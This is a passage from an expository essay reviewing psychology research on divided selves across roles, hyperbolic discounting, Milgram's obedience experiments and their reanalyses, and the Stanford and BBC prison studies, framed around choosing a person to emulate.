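Donahue, Robins and colleagues (1993), in *The Divided Self*, asked college students and middle-aged women to describe themselves in each of several roles. The students rated how well 60 adjectives fitted them as a student, employee, son or daughter, friend and romantic partner. The researchers calculated how closely each person's descriptions matched, and called a poor match self-concept differentiation. In both groups, people who described themselves very differently in different roles were less well adjusted.

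*The divided self and psychological (mal) adjustment* (2013), a meta-analysis of 54 samples, found the same link overall. The link was stronger in more individualistic cultures, so behaving differently with different people may trouble people most where others expect them to be consistent. It is also uncertain whether differentiation affects adjustment or the reverse, and Donahue and colleagues themselves examined how adjustment affects differentiation.

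Part of the trouble may come from being unsure who one is, rather than from having different selves. *The Divided Self Revisited* tested 133 students and 31 psychiatric inpatients and found that adjustment depended more on self-concept clarity, which is how clear and confident people are about who they are. Someone can be strict at work and silly at home and still be very clear about who they are.

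Sheldon, Ryan and colleagues (1997), in *Trait Self and True Self*, asked 193 students to rate themselves on 40 adjectives in each of the same five roles. The students also rated how authentic they felt in each role, for example whether they had freely chosen to be this way or were this way only because they had to be. They rated themselves most conscientious as employees and least conscientious as friends. They were also most extraverted and least neurotic as friends, and felt least authentic as students and employees.

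Differentiation correlated at 0.37 with depression and −0.42 with self-esteem, while average authenticity correlated at −0.38 and 0.48. When the researchers considered the two together, each still predicted wellbeing, but the contribution of differentiation fell by about half. Students who felt more authentic in a role were more satisfied in it. Once the researchers controlled for authenticity, how closely students resembled their general selves in the role did not help predict satisfaction. This resembles James's distinction, because people seem to suffer more from becoming someone they don't want to be than from changing.

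Roberts and Donahue (1994), in *One Personality, Multiple Selves*, also found that middle-aged women saw themselves differently in different roles, such as parent and worker, but that these descriptions were highly correlated. The women's general descriptions of themselves predicted outcomes moderately well in every role, while their descriptions of themselves in one role predicted outcomes strongly in that role but not in the others. An employer would therefore learn more from how someone describes themselves at work than from their general description. If we can't foresee what role an emulated person will have, we have to rely on the general description, which applies more widely but is less accurate.

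Ching, Church and colleagues (2013), in *Cross-cultural generalizability of the Personality and Role Identity Structural Model (PRISM)*, report that in earlier work the same trait correlated at 0.49 to 0.61 between a romantic relationship and another important role, and at 0.50 on average between work and home. So about two thirds of people who are more conscientious than average at work are also more conscientious than average at home. Correlations between the work and home descriptions fell by 39% to 69% when researchers controlled for the general trait, so a general self accounts for roughly half of what the two descriptions share. Ching and colleagues found the same structure in the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, China and Japan, with few cultural differences.

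These correlations are far higher than the 0.13 that Mischel and Peake found between different kinds of conscientious behaviour, partly because the same person fills in all the forms, often in one sitting. Sheldon and colleagues' figures imply that openness correlated at about 0.70 between any two roles, but their openness questions were too unreliable for the trait alone to produce a correlation that high. Some students must have given the same answer to the same word on every page, perhaps out of habit, or perhaps because someone who is artistic is artistic in every role.

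### Successive selves

George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, divides a person by time. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001) he argues that people's preferences change predictably as a reward gets closer, so that the person who makes a plan and the person who has to carry it out want different things. The cause is the way people discount delayed rewards:

present value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Here *k* measures impatience. Suppose Tom can have £60 on a certain day or £100 ten days later, and his *k* is 0.1 per day, which is high but makes the arithmetic easy.

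| Days until the £60 is due | Present value of £60 | Present value of £100 | Tom prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | £15 | £20 | £100 |
| 15 | £24 | £28.60 | £100 |
| 5 | £40 | £40 | neither |
| 0 | £60 | £50 | £60 |

Tom can take £60 on one date or wait longer for £100. A month before the £60 is due, he plans to wait. Five days before, he begins to waver, and when the day comes he takes it, though he has learned nothing new. If each day of delay reduced value by the same percentage, the £100 would always be worth the same multiple of the £60, and he would never change his mind. Tom's pattern is called hyperbolic discounting, in which a short delay matters more when it is close.

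The earlier Tom knows what the later one will do and may try to stop him, for example by asking a friend to hold the money. Ainslie thinks that people also bargain with their future selves through personal rules. Suppose that Tom faces this choice every 30 days and believes that whatever he does today he will also do the next three times. Taking £60 on all four occasions is now worth about £89.60 to him, and waiting on all four about £91.60, so he waits. But the rule depends on Tom believing that one lapse will lead to others, and if he persuades himself that today is an exception, he takes the £60.

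The evidence for such flips depends on what people are choosing. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) found little inconsistency in choices about money. But when people chose how much tedious work to do immediately, they put off more of it than they had planned to. Those who did this most were also more likely to accept a commitment to stick to their earlier plan.

A conflict between planning ahead and giving in to temptation does not require separate selves in Bromberg's sense. Ainslie showed in the 1970s that some pigeons will peck a key whose only effect is to prevent a later temptation from appearing. Pigeons presumably do not have several selves with separate life stories, so a single creature with a single way of valuing food can produce the conflict.

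### Several selves or one complicated person

Ana's if-then profile completely describes how she behaves with her boss and her friends. The claim that she has a timid self and a bold one would describe the same behaviour, so it adds something only if it predicts what the profile leaves open. It would do that if it predicted whether the supposed selves have different final goals (things they want for their own sake), whether one lacks memories that another has, or whether each endorses what the others do. The versions described above differ on these three points.

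| Version | What a self is | Different final goals? | Separate memory? | Do selves reject one another's acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James | The side a person shows one group, and the group's image of it | Sometimes, when selves compete | No | If the division is discordant |
| Bromberg | A state with its own feelings, memories and motives | Yes | Partly | Often, if the states are poorly linked |
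| Schwartz | An inner character with a job | No, all want to protect the person | Partly, since exiles hold painful memories | Yes, until therapy reconciles them |
| McConnell | Self-knowledge tied to a context | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Ainslie | A person's preferences at one time | No, the same rewards with different weights | No | Yes |

To test Ana's goals, someone could ask her in confidence, just after she has agreed to her boss's dangerous plan, whether she hopes somebody else will stop it. If she does, she wants what she would want among her friends, and fear kept her quiet. If she sincerely wants the plan to go ahead, and an hour later wants it stopped without having learned anything new, her goals have changed with the people around her.

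Hardly any research tests whether a person's goals differ from role to role. The closest may be a 2012 study by Ella Daniel and colleagues, in which adolescents in Israel and Germany rated the importance of values differently when thinking of themselves as family members, as students and as members of their country. But asking people about a role encourages them to say what the role requires, so the ratings may describe rules they know more than goals they have.

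The evidence on memory is clearer, and it counts against separate selves in most people. Every student in the role studies could describe all five roles in one session, so if the roles were separate selves, the one answering knew the other four well. Surroundings may affect what people recall. In a 1975 experiment, divers remembered word lists better in the place where they had learned them, on land or under water, but a 2021 replication did not find the effect. Even in the original experiment, the divers forgot only some words on a list, not the dives themselves.

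The remaining issue is endorsement, and here ordinary people do seem divided. The students in Sheldon and colleagues' study disowned some of how they behaved as students and employees, and Tom disapproves in advance of what he will do on the day. But when the disapproval runs in only one direction, the person may have a single set of standards and sometimes fail to meet them. A man who is ashamed when sober of what he did when drunk, and was ashamed even at the time, has one set of standards that he fails to meet when he drinks. It is more worrying if, when drunk, he sincerely despises his sober caution, because then his judgements in one state don't represent his judgements in the other. The role studies can't distinguish these cases because participants gave all their judgements at once. A researcher would have to ask people about their weekend behaviour while they were at work, and about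 their work behaviour at the weekend.

Anyone choosing a person to emulate could ask the same questions, and the answers might matter more than how much the candidate varies. A judge who is severe in court and indulgent at home, and who would defend both ways of acting in either place, has the harmonious division that James described. She can promise in one setting how she will act in another, and she can agree to limits on a copy of herself with some hope that the copy will accept them. If a candidate makes the same promise but despises it whenever she is with different people, only one of her selves has made it.

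## Whether people abandon their values under orders

A person can hold and defend the same values in every setting, yet act against them when someone in authority insists. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, tested how often this happens in 1961 and 1962. Researchers who have studied his archive disagree about whether his experiments proved, as many people believe, that ordinary people will do terrible things under orders. They also disagree about what went on in his participants' minds.

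### What Milgram did

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment on 40 men aged 20 to 50 who were told it was a study of memory. They received $4.50, which they could keep whatever happened. Each man met a mild, likeable accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. The two drew slips to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner, but both slips said "Teacher", so the accountant always became the learner. The experimenter, played by a biology teacher in a grey technician's coat, had the learner strapped into a chair in the next room with an electrode on his wrist, and said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.

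The participant then tested the learner's memory for pairs of words. For each wrong answer he had to press the next switch on a machine with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts. The labels went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The participant had felt a real 45-volt shock from the machine, but the learner received none. In this version the learner did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again after 315 volts and then went silent. The experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer.

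If the participant objected, the experimenter replied with up to four set phrases, in order: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue" and "You have no other choice, you must go on". A man who still refused after the fourth could stop.

In Milgram's obedience experiment, 40 men were ordered to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. None stopped before 300 volts, five stopped there, nine more stopped by 375, and the other 26 went to 450. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the result, and the most pessimistic expected 3 people in 100 to reach the end. *The Perils of Obedience* reports that psychiatrists expected about one person in a thousand to reach the end in a version with louder protests, where 25 of 40 did.

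Many of the men in Milgram's obedience experiment sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 laughed nervously. An observer watched a confident businessman become a twitching wreck within 20 minutes. The man muttered "Oh God, let's stop it" but obeyed to the end. Others stayed calm throughout. Milgram concluded that many participants were "acting against their own values".

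### Twenty-three versions

The 65% obedience rate in this version is the best-known figure. Because only 40 men took part, the true rate for such people could have been anywhere from about 50% to 78%, and Milgram ran 22 other versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, found that the average social psychology textbook mentions seven or eight versions. They combined 21 versions, with 740 participants, and found that 323 people, or 43.6%, went to 450 volts, so most refused at some point.

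They left out two versions in which obeying meant stopping. In one, the experimenter told the participant to stop while the learner insisted on continuing, and all 20 participants stopped. The table shows some of the remaining versions.

| What happened | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches, and the participant only read out the words | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urged the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
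| The learner pounded on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| The learner cried out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The participant had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter left and could be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| The learner was a friend or relative of the participant | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
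| The participant chose the shock level himself | 1 of 40 |

Haslam, Loughnan and Perry coded each version for 14 features and estimated the effect of each while holding the others constant. Obedience was much lower when the experimenter gave no explicit direction to increase the shocks, when fellow teachers refused, and when the learner was close by or someone the participant knew. It was also lower when two experimenters contradicted each other. Some features that textbooks emphasize had no clear effect. When the experiment moved from Yale to a dingy office in the industrial town of Bridgeport, 19 of 40 participants obeyed, but the difference was not statistically reliable. One version changed only the actors playing the experimenter and the learner, and obedience went from 26 to 20 of 40. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so the smaller differences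 in the table are weak evidence of a real effect.

Each man took part only once, so the figures can't show whether one who refused would have refused again a month later, but they can show how much the situation changed the average man's propensity to obey. If two groups are alike, that change equals the difference between their rates of obedience. The rate was 62.5% when the learner cried out from the next room, and 10% when two fellow teachers also refused. So the refusal of two strangers lowered the average man's propensity by about 52 percentage points, though with groups of 40 the true figure could be anywhere from 35 to 70. Since no one's propensity can fall by more than 100 points, at least about half of the men can't have been fixed obeyers or fixed refusers.

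### Later versions

No ethics committee would now allow Milgram's original procedure. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a shortened form that stops at the tenth switch, 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. After hearing this demand, 28 of 40 people were ready to continue, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's comparable version. Of those 33, 26 went on to the end. If Burger's participants were similar, a little over half of his 40 would have done the same, but his experiment couldn't test this. He also screened out people who seemed likely to find the experience too upsetting, and some of them might have refused to continue.

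In a Polish study published in 2017, Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues ended the experiment at the tenth switch, which 72 of 80 people pressed. This was a much easier test than Milgram's, so the result doesn't show that people were more obedient than his participants. Most of Milgram's refusals came after the learner had protested strongly, and most of the switches marked as dangerous come after the tenth.

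In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) used the same stopping point but removed the learner's demand to be let out. Milgram's "teachers" never taught anything, so half of the 80 participants in this study first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables, while the other half only tested him. Nine of the 40 who had taught refused before the end, compared with four of the 40 examiners. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the study would have needed roughly 135 people in each group to be likely to detect an effect of that size. The experimenter had to give more prompts to the people who had taught, and this difference was statistically significant. Working briefly with the victim may therefore make people hesitate, but it's uncertain whether it makes them stop.

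The closest thing to a full repetition of Milgram's experiment was a fake television game show in Paris, in which the shocks went up to 460 volts. A well-known weather presenter served as the authority, and as her last prompt she asked what the audience would think. In the standard version, 81% of 32 people went to the end. In another version, a production assistant rushed on stage to say that the game was immoral, and 74% still went to the end. When the presenter left, only two of seven people did. That group is tiny, but the drop resembles the one in Milgram's version without an experimenter.

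### Handing over responsibility

Milgram's own explanation, from 1974, was that people have two ways of acting. Usually they direct their own conduct, but under an authority they accept, they can enter what he called an agentic state, in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible. On this account, obedient people keep their values but stop applying them to what they are doing.

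Some evidence from Milgram's obedience experiments fits the idea that people abandon their values under orders. Almost everybody continued when another person pressed the switches. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz analysed 91 interviews that the experimenter had recorded immediately after the sessions. Jarrett (2017) reports in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* that just under 60% of the 46 obedient people said at least once that they had been following instructions.

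Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the learner, the experimenter and themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski report that people who refused mostly blamed themselves, while obedient people blamed the experimenter only slightly more than themselves. This fits poorly with the idea that obedient people feel like instruments. But participants answered after the experiment, and may have felt more responsible by then than they had while giving the shocks.

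Critics also point out that only the last of the four prompts is plainly an order, and that it always failed. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from an authority can work as a command, and that telling people they had no choice broke a promise that they could withdraw. In Milgram's 1963 account, though, the assurance concerned only the money. The prompts are also flawed as evidence because the experimenter used them in order. The only people who heard the fourth had already resisted the other three, and they would have been the hardest to persuade whatever he said.

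### Serving a good cause

Alex Haslam (not the Haslam who combined Milgram's versions) and Stephen Reicher think that participants continued because they believed in what the experimenter was doing, which they call engaged followership. In *Questioning authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney argue that obedient participants saw the experimenter as being on their side and committed to a worthwhile science, and identified less with the learner. In their experiment with the four prompts, the one that appealed to the needs of the experiment worked best. They also report that the more a version of Milgram's experiment encouraged people to identify with the experimenter over the learner, the more people obeyed.

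If they are right, the participants acted on one of their values, the advancement of knowledge, at the expense of another, rather than abandoning their values. This would be bad news for anybody who chose a person to emulate for their devotion to a cause, because an unscrupulous leader would appeal to that devotion.

The evidence linking identification to obedience is weaker than it looks. Social psychologists and students rated how far each version of Milgram's experiment encouraged identification, and the psychologists probably already knew the results. Grzyb and Dolinski add that the experiment with the prompts took place online, where nobody was harmed or faced real pressure. They cite newer work in which people obeyed just as much when the experimenter presented the study as a commercial marketing test.

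Interviews with Milgram's participants are also evidence against Haslam and Reicher's view that people obeyed because they believed in the scientific work. Jarrett reports that fewer than 25% of the obedient participants mentioned the importance of the experiment, and only six of all 91 interviewees used the word "science" or "scientific". Haslam and Reicher rely partly on a survey in which former participants said they were glad to have helped research, but participants completed it weeks or months later, after Milgram had told them the study's real purpose and how valuable it was.

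Still, someone can be loyal to a project without saying so, and the interview percentages add up to well over 100, so many people gave more than one reason. Commitment to the cause probably explains part of why some participants obeyed, but it fails as a general account.

### Doubting that anyone was hurt

If participants thought that the shocks were fake, obeying did not go against their values. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), Gina Perry, Brannigan and colleagues published an analysis by Taketo Murata, one of Milgram's assistants, that Milgram had never released. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed that they were hurting the learner gave weaker shocks on average than the others. If belief made no difference, this would happen in at least 18 versions only about one time in 190. In PsyPost's *Unpublished data from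 Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), Perry says participants used common sense, which convinced some of them and not others.

But obeying could instead have led participants to report doubts. Someone who has just gone up to 450 volts has a strong reason to remember having doubted that the shocks were real. When Milgram's 1963 participants were asked how painful the last shocks had been, their average answer was 13.42 on a scale that ended at 14.

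The interviews suggest that participants were somewhere between believing and disbelieving that the shocks were real. Jarrett reports that 72% of the obedient participants said at some point that the learner hadn't really been harmed. One told the experimenter, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me". He thought a responsible person was in charge, which is close to Milgram's explanation, and doesn't seem to have thought the machine was a prop.

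Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) argue in *True believers* that disbelief in the shocks cannot easily explain how people behaved in these experiments and their many replications, and doesn't match what participants said about them. Participants' trembling is only moderate evidence that they believed the shocks were real. In a 2006 experiment led by Mel Slater, people gave shocks to a woman they knew was computer-generated, and those who could see and hear her still showed bodily signs of stress.

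Disbelief probably made some people more obedient, and there is no good way to tell from the archive how many. Disbelief would be a larger problem with an emulated person, who could suspect at any moment that the people they were harming were part of a simulation.

### Wearing people down

David Kaposi and David Sumeghy analysed 136 recordings from four versions of Milgram's experiment similar to the standard one, to find out whether obedient participants did what the experimenter had asked (Petrova, 2026, *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*). In each shock sequence, the participant was supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient participants followed this procedure throughout. They broke it in 48.4% of their sequences on average, often by reading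 the next question while the learner was screaming and couldn't have heard it. Participants who later quit had broken it in 30.6% of their sequences.

Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the memory test had broken down. The experimenter rarely corrected anybody, and they think his silence left participants with no rules except the expectation that the shocks would continue. They regard this as a form of coercion and doubt that participants were freely choosing to obey. In *Milgram and Beyond*, a plan for research on 210 sessions, Kaposi questions Milgram's whole picture of a participant choosing between two options.

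The gap between 48.4% and 30.6% may reflect little difference between the two groups, because the procedure broke down more as the protests grew, and those who quit missed the later stages. If everybody broke the procedure in 20% of the first ten sequences and 60% of the rest, someone who gave all 30 shocks would break it 47% of the time. Someone who quit after 14 shocks would break it 31% of the time, though the two behaved identically until one left.

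The collapse of the test is good evidence against the idea that people obeyed out of commitment to science, because committed assistants would have tried to keep it going. It is less clearly evidence of coercion. People might read over the screams because they feel trapped, want to get it over with, or have stopped caring about the learner, and Kaposi and Sumeghy accept that they can't tell which from the tapes.

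Other recordings are more direct evidence of coercion. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Psych, Lies, and Audiotape*, the actor playing the experimenter kept to his script only in the first two versions, and afterwards Milgram let him improvise. The actor prompted one woman 26 times before she gave in, and Milgram counted her as obedient. She got the same score as a man who had pressed every switch without complaint, because both reached 450 volts, but anyone deciding which of them to trust would want to know about her 26 refusals.

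### Who refused

Milgram thought personality must play some part in obedience but said he had not found out how. He and Alan Elms found in a 1966 study that fully obedient participants scored higher on a measure of authoritarianism. Elms (2009) recalls that he and Milgram competed at guessing who would obey. They learned to recognise points after which a participant would probably go to the end, but their predictions never became fully accurate. They had watched many people in that exact situation, so they had much more evidence than anyone choosing a person to emulate would have.

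The best-known result on personality comes from the game show in Paris. About eight months after the show, Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues telephoned the participants with what seemed to be an unrelated opinion poll, and 66 of them answered questions about the five broad personality traits. *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (2015) reports that people who were more agreeable (r = 0.26) or more conscientious (r = 0.34) had given stronger shocks. The other three traits made no difference.

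Most people want these traits in a colleague. Conscientious people do what they have agreed to do, and agreeable people dislike upsetting others, including the host in a television studio. If this result is right, a committee that chose a trusted person for being reliable and considerate might choose someone slightly more likely than average to follow a bad order.

There are several reasons not to rely on this result. With 66 people, the true correlation for agreeableness could be as low as 0.03 or as high as 0.47. About three quarters of the group obeyed to the end, which left few refusers to compare them with. People described their personalities eight months later, so taking part could have changed their answers. For example, a man who had followed the host's orders might prefer to think of himself as dutiful. Bègue and colleagues answer that the five traits are fairly stable and that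 the delay would have weakened any such effect. They also mention a 2012 study of an unethical request in which no standard personality measure distinguished those who complied from those who didn't.

The political findings were similar in size. People further to the left gave weaker shocks, with a correlation of 0.32. Among the 31 women, those more willing to protest, for example by joining unofficial strikes, also gave weaker shocks, but this was not so among the 35 men. Splitting a small sample this way often produces differences by chance.

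Compassion may affect how soon people object more than whether they stop. In Burger's experiment, people who scored higher on empathic concern showed reluctance earlier but were no more likely to refuse. Objecting still predicts quitting to some extent, since Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of Milgram's sessions in which most people who quit had already needed prompting. Scientific American reports newer findings that people who place more value on care and fairness are more sensitive to a victim's suffering. But sensitivity to suffering was common among Milgram's participants, and most of the 40 men in his first version gave every shock anyway.

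### Whether obedient people still had their values

The strain Milgram saw could mean that people kept a core of values even as they obeyed. It could also mean that the core was weakening, and that people found this unpleasant.

The best evidence that people kept their values is what they did when they had less need to obey. Only one man in 40 went to 450 volts when participants could choose the level. Milgram reported in 1974 that when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, some participants secretly gave weaker shocks than he had ordered and assured him that they were following instructions. This is hard to explain if they had stopped caring about the learner. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a comparison by Raphaël Künstler, who found that about 55% of people completed the shocks in versions where stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, against about 11% where it didn't. Many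 of those who obeyed may have wanted to stop but been unable to face telling the experimenter.

Milgram similarly argues in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965) that two fellow teachers who refused to continue freed participants to do what their own values already favoured. Two obedient teachers raised obedience by only about 10 points, much less than the two rebels lowered it. If participants had simply copied whoever was beside them, the two effects should have been about equally strong. The difference is what we'd expect if most participants already wanted to stop.

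Distress alone is weaker evidence that people kept their values while obeying. A man may sweat because he is hurting someone, because he is about to offend a professor, or because he is afraid of looking foolish. People who stayed calm are even harder to interpret, since they may have doubted that the harm was real, trusted the experimenter, or not cared.

In the 1963 experiment, all 14 men who refused gave 20 shocks before stopping, but the learner had agreed to take part and hadn't complained until the twentieth. Nine of the 14 stopped there or one switch later, when he was pounding on the wall. The other five had stopped by 375 volts, and the remaining 26 men went through five more switches, including both marked "XXX". If each man had been weighing the learner's pain against the orders at every step, some of the 26 should have stopped as the labels got worse. People seem to have reconsidered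 when the learner did something new, and once he fell silent nothing prompted them to reconsider again.

I think most participants most likely kept their aversion to hurting people, but it failed to control what they did. A value that only makes someone tremble while they press the switch isn't guiding their choices, so it doesn't count as a motivational core. It's also possible that these men did have a core, in which keeping a commitment to someone ranked above sparing a stranger pain. They would then have acted on their real priorities, which differed from the ones they would have described beforehand. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to watch the same person face similar conflicts with and without an authority in the room, and no experiment on obedience has done that.

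The remedy depends on whether a person's aversion to harm persists under orders or disappears. If it persists, an employer could make it more effective by giving the person a way to stop without confrontation and colleagues who are willing to refuse. Copies of the same person might be poor colleagues for this purpose, since they would tend to give in at the same point. If the aversion disappears, better working conditions won't bring it back in time.

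Asking people afterwards is a poor way to find out whether they abandoned their values under orders. Haslam, Reicher and Birney report that after Milgram explained the scientific purpose of his study, many participants came to accept what they had done, and some became enthusiastic about it. An emulated person who had followed a bad order might defend doing so just as sincerely.

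## Whether a role can replace a person's motives

Milgram's participants had an experimenter telling them to go on. In August 1971 the Stanford psychologist Philip Zimbardo assigned young men to be guards or prisoners, with nobody prompting them at every step, and he concluded that a role can make decent people cruel. If he was right, the job an emulated person is given might matter more than the character they were chosen for.

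### The Stanford prison study

In *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* (1973), Haney, Banks and Zimbardo report that 75 men answered a newspaper advertisement for a psychological study of "prison life" that paid $15 a day for up to two weeks. The researchers chose the 24 who seemed most stable and mature, and randomly assigned half to be guards and half to be prisoners. The results come from ten prisoners and eleven guards.

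Palo Alto police arrested the prisoners at home without warning. The prison was a basement corridor in the psychology building. Each prisoner had to stand naked in the yard and then put on a numbered smock, an ankle chain and a cap made from a nylon stocking. Guards wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses, carried batons, and went home after eight-hour shifts. The researchers told the guards to keep reasonable order and not to hit anybody. Zimbardo played the prison's superintendent.

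The guards soon went far beyond keeping order. They stretched the roll calls from about ten minutes to several hours and made 61 of the 67 insults recorded on videotape. Beginning on the second day, four prisoners broke down in tears, rage and anxiety, and the researchers released them. A fifth left with a rash that the researchers attributed to stress. Zimbardo stopped the study after six days, partly because Christina Maslach, a psychologist who saw the prison as an outsider, objected to what was going on. The remaining prisoners were delighted, but most of the guards seemed sorry to stop.

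Haney and colleagues concluded that the guards' aggression was a "natural" consequence of wearing the uniform and having the power that came with it. They had some evidence that the guards were not just acting. Guards alone with a prisoner, out of range of the recording equipment, often harassed him more than they did in the yard. One guard thought the researchers were too soft and tried to keep a prisoner in the solitary confinement closet all night without their knowledge.

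Random assignment supports part of the conclusion. The guards and prisoners had similar average scores on personality tests beforehand, so the large differences in their behavior came from their roles and how the researchers had set up those roles. But random assignment can't explain why the guards differed from one another, since they all had the same role. At least a third became far more aggressive than the researchers had expected, others were tough but fair, and a few hardly ever used their power.

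The researchers reported that personality tests could not predict which guards would turn cruel, but with only eleven guards this means little. A correlation would have had to exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant, and few personality traits predict anything that well. The researchers had also picked the most normal volunteers, which left fewer differences to find, and they admit that their design was not the strongest possible test of personality against situation. Prisoners who scored higher on a measure of authoritarianism did stay in the prison longer, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though this was based on only ten people.

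### How the researchers coached the guards

Haney and colleagues write that they deliberately gave the guards only minimal guidelines. But Reicher and Haslam (2006), in *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, quote Zimbardo telling the guards at their briefing they could create "feelings of boredom, a sense of fear to some degree". He also told them the prisoners would have no privacy and no freedom of action.

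Critics had been questioning the study's methods since 1975, according to the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*. The French researcher Thibault Le Texier went through the study's archive for a book, published in French in 2018 and later in English, and for a 2019 article. He found that the researchers had directly asked the guards to behave in certain ways, and he argues that the researchers had largely written their conclusions in advance.

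The archive includes a recording of the warden, an undergraduate named David Jaffe, talking to a guard who had been hanging back. Jaffe told him that every guard had to be a "tough guard", explained that by tough he meant firm and involved, and said the study could help reform prisons. The guard answered that he wasn't very tough.

Haslam, Reicher and Jay Van Bavel analyse this conversation in *Rethinking the nature of cruelty* (2019). They call Jaffe's approach identity leadership, in which a leader persuades people that "we" behave in a certain way and that doing so serves a shared cause. In Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, they write that assigning people to play guards did not by itself make them cruel.

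Zimbardo (2018), in *Philip Zimbardo's Response to Recent Criticisms of the Stanford Prison Experiment*, defended the study by arguing that Jaffe's pressure on the guard was mild compared with the pressure that real prisons and armies put on their staff. He also accused Le Texier of attacking him personally and ignoring data that contradicted the criticism. Reicher, Haslam and Van Bavel, in *Time to change the story*, wrote that there was no longer any excuse for repeating the old account, though the two sides later issued a joint statement.

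Zimbardo's point about real prisons is a good one, since most people who take up a role have a boss, but it changes his conclusion. If guards turn cruel because someone in charge tells them toughness is part of the job, the role and its leaders together cause the cruelty, and different leaders could produce different guards. Sydney Lovibond and colleagues tested this in Australia in 1979 by running mock prisons under different regimes. When they trained guards to respect the prisoners as individuals and involve them in decisions, guards and prisoners both behaved far less aggressively than those at Stanford.

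Coaching doesn't fully explain the guards' behavior either. One guard hid a prisoner's punishment from the researchers, which nobody had coached him to do. Jaffe's appeal also seems to have worked poorly on the guard he was addressing, who never became one of the harsh ones.

The milder guards are the people a committee would want to copy. One said that when the others' behaviour bothered him, he usually walked out and took another duty. Another was upset enough to consider asking to become a prisoner, but never asked. These men let the cruelty go on, but the role does not seem to have replaced their motives, because they still disliked it.

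### Who answers the advertisement

Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland suspected that an advertisement for a study of prison life attracts unusual people. For *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), they recruited students with two almost identical advertisements, one of which left out the words "of prison life". The volunteers for the prison study scored higher than the others on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism, social dominance and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate people). They scored lower on empathy and altruism.

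Self-selection could explain why so many of the Stanford guards turned cruel, though not why they behaved differently from the prisoners, who had answered the same advertisement. Suppose that one in five ordinary students would become a cruel guard, and that these are the students who score highest on some measure of aggressiveness. If the volunteers scored half a standard deviation higher on average, about 37% of them would be above the same cutoff, nearly doubling the number of cruel guards.

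Haney and Zimbardo disputed this criticism in 2009. Their best evidence is that the average guard and the average prisoner at Stanford scored between the 40th and 60th percentiles for men on all eight scales of the main personality test, including empathy and trustworthiness. Carnahan and McFarland's students also grew up after the Stanford study had become famous, so some of them, unlike the men of 1971, may have known what a prison study was likely to involve. Carnahan and McFarland's result is good evidence that people choose roles that suit them, but weaker evidence that the men who came to Stanford did so.

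McFarland and Carnahan (2009) replied in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* that the Stanford study leaves out how people choose a role and are chosen for it before they take it up. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, they also think that similar people brought together may weaken one another's restraint.

### The BBC prison study

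In December 2001 Reicher and Haslam, who later attributed Milgram's results to the participants' loyalty to his project, ran their own prison study with the BBC, which filmed it for television. They chose 15 men from 332 applicants. To make the guards and prisoners comparable, they sorted the men into groups of three with similar scores on racism, authoritarianism and social dominance, then randomly picked one man from each group to be a guard.

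The guards had keys, better food, an isolation cell, and the power to put prisoners on bread and water. The researchers told them to make the institution run smoothly by whatever method they chose, except violence. They also told everyone that one prisoner could earn promotion to guard on the third day, and that nobody would change groups after that.

Reicher and Haslam had expected the guards to identify with their privileged position from the start, but several disliked it. They worried about becoming tyrants, and offered some prisoners their leftovers. They could not agree on how strict to be. The one guard who tried hard to impose discipline gave up for lack of support.

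At first many of the prisoners worked for promotion. One said he would like to be a guard because "they get all the luxuries". Once promotion was no longer possible, he and his cellmates began planning together to defeat the guards. His conduct had reversed within days. His role as a prisoner was the same, but he could no longer leave it through promotion. He may have wanted the same thing throughout, which was to live better than a prisoner did.

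On the evening of the sixth day, prisoners broke out of their cell, occupied the guards' quarters and ended the regime. Most of the men then agreed to run the prison as a commune of equals. It worked well at first, but some of the former rebels felt left out and stopped cooperating, and the others had no way to deal with them. Four men proposed a harsher prison with themselves as guards. The researchers ended the study on the eighth day because their rules forbade the force the new guards would have needed.

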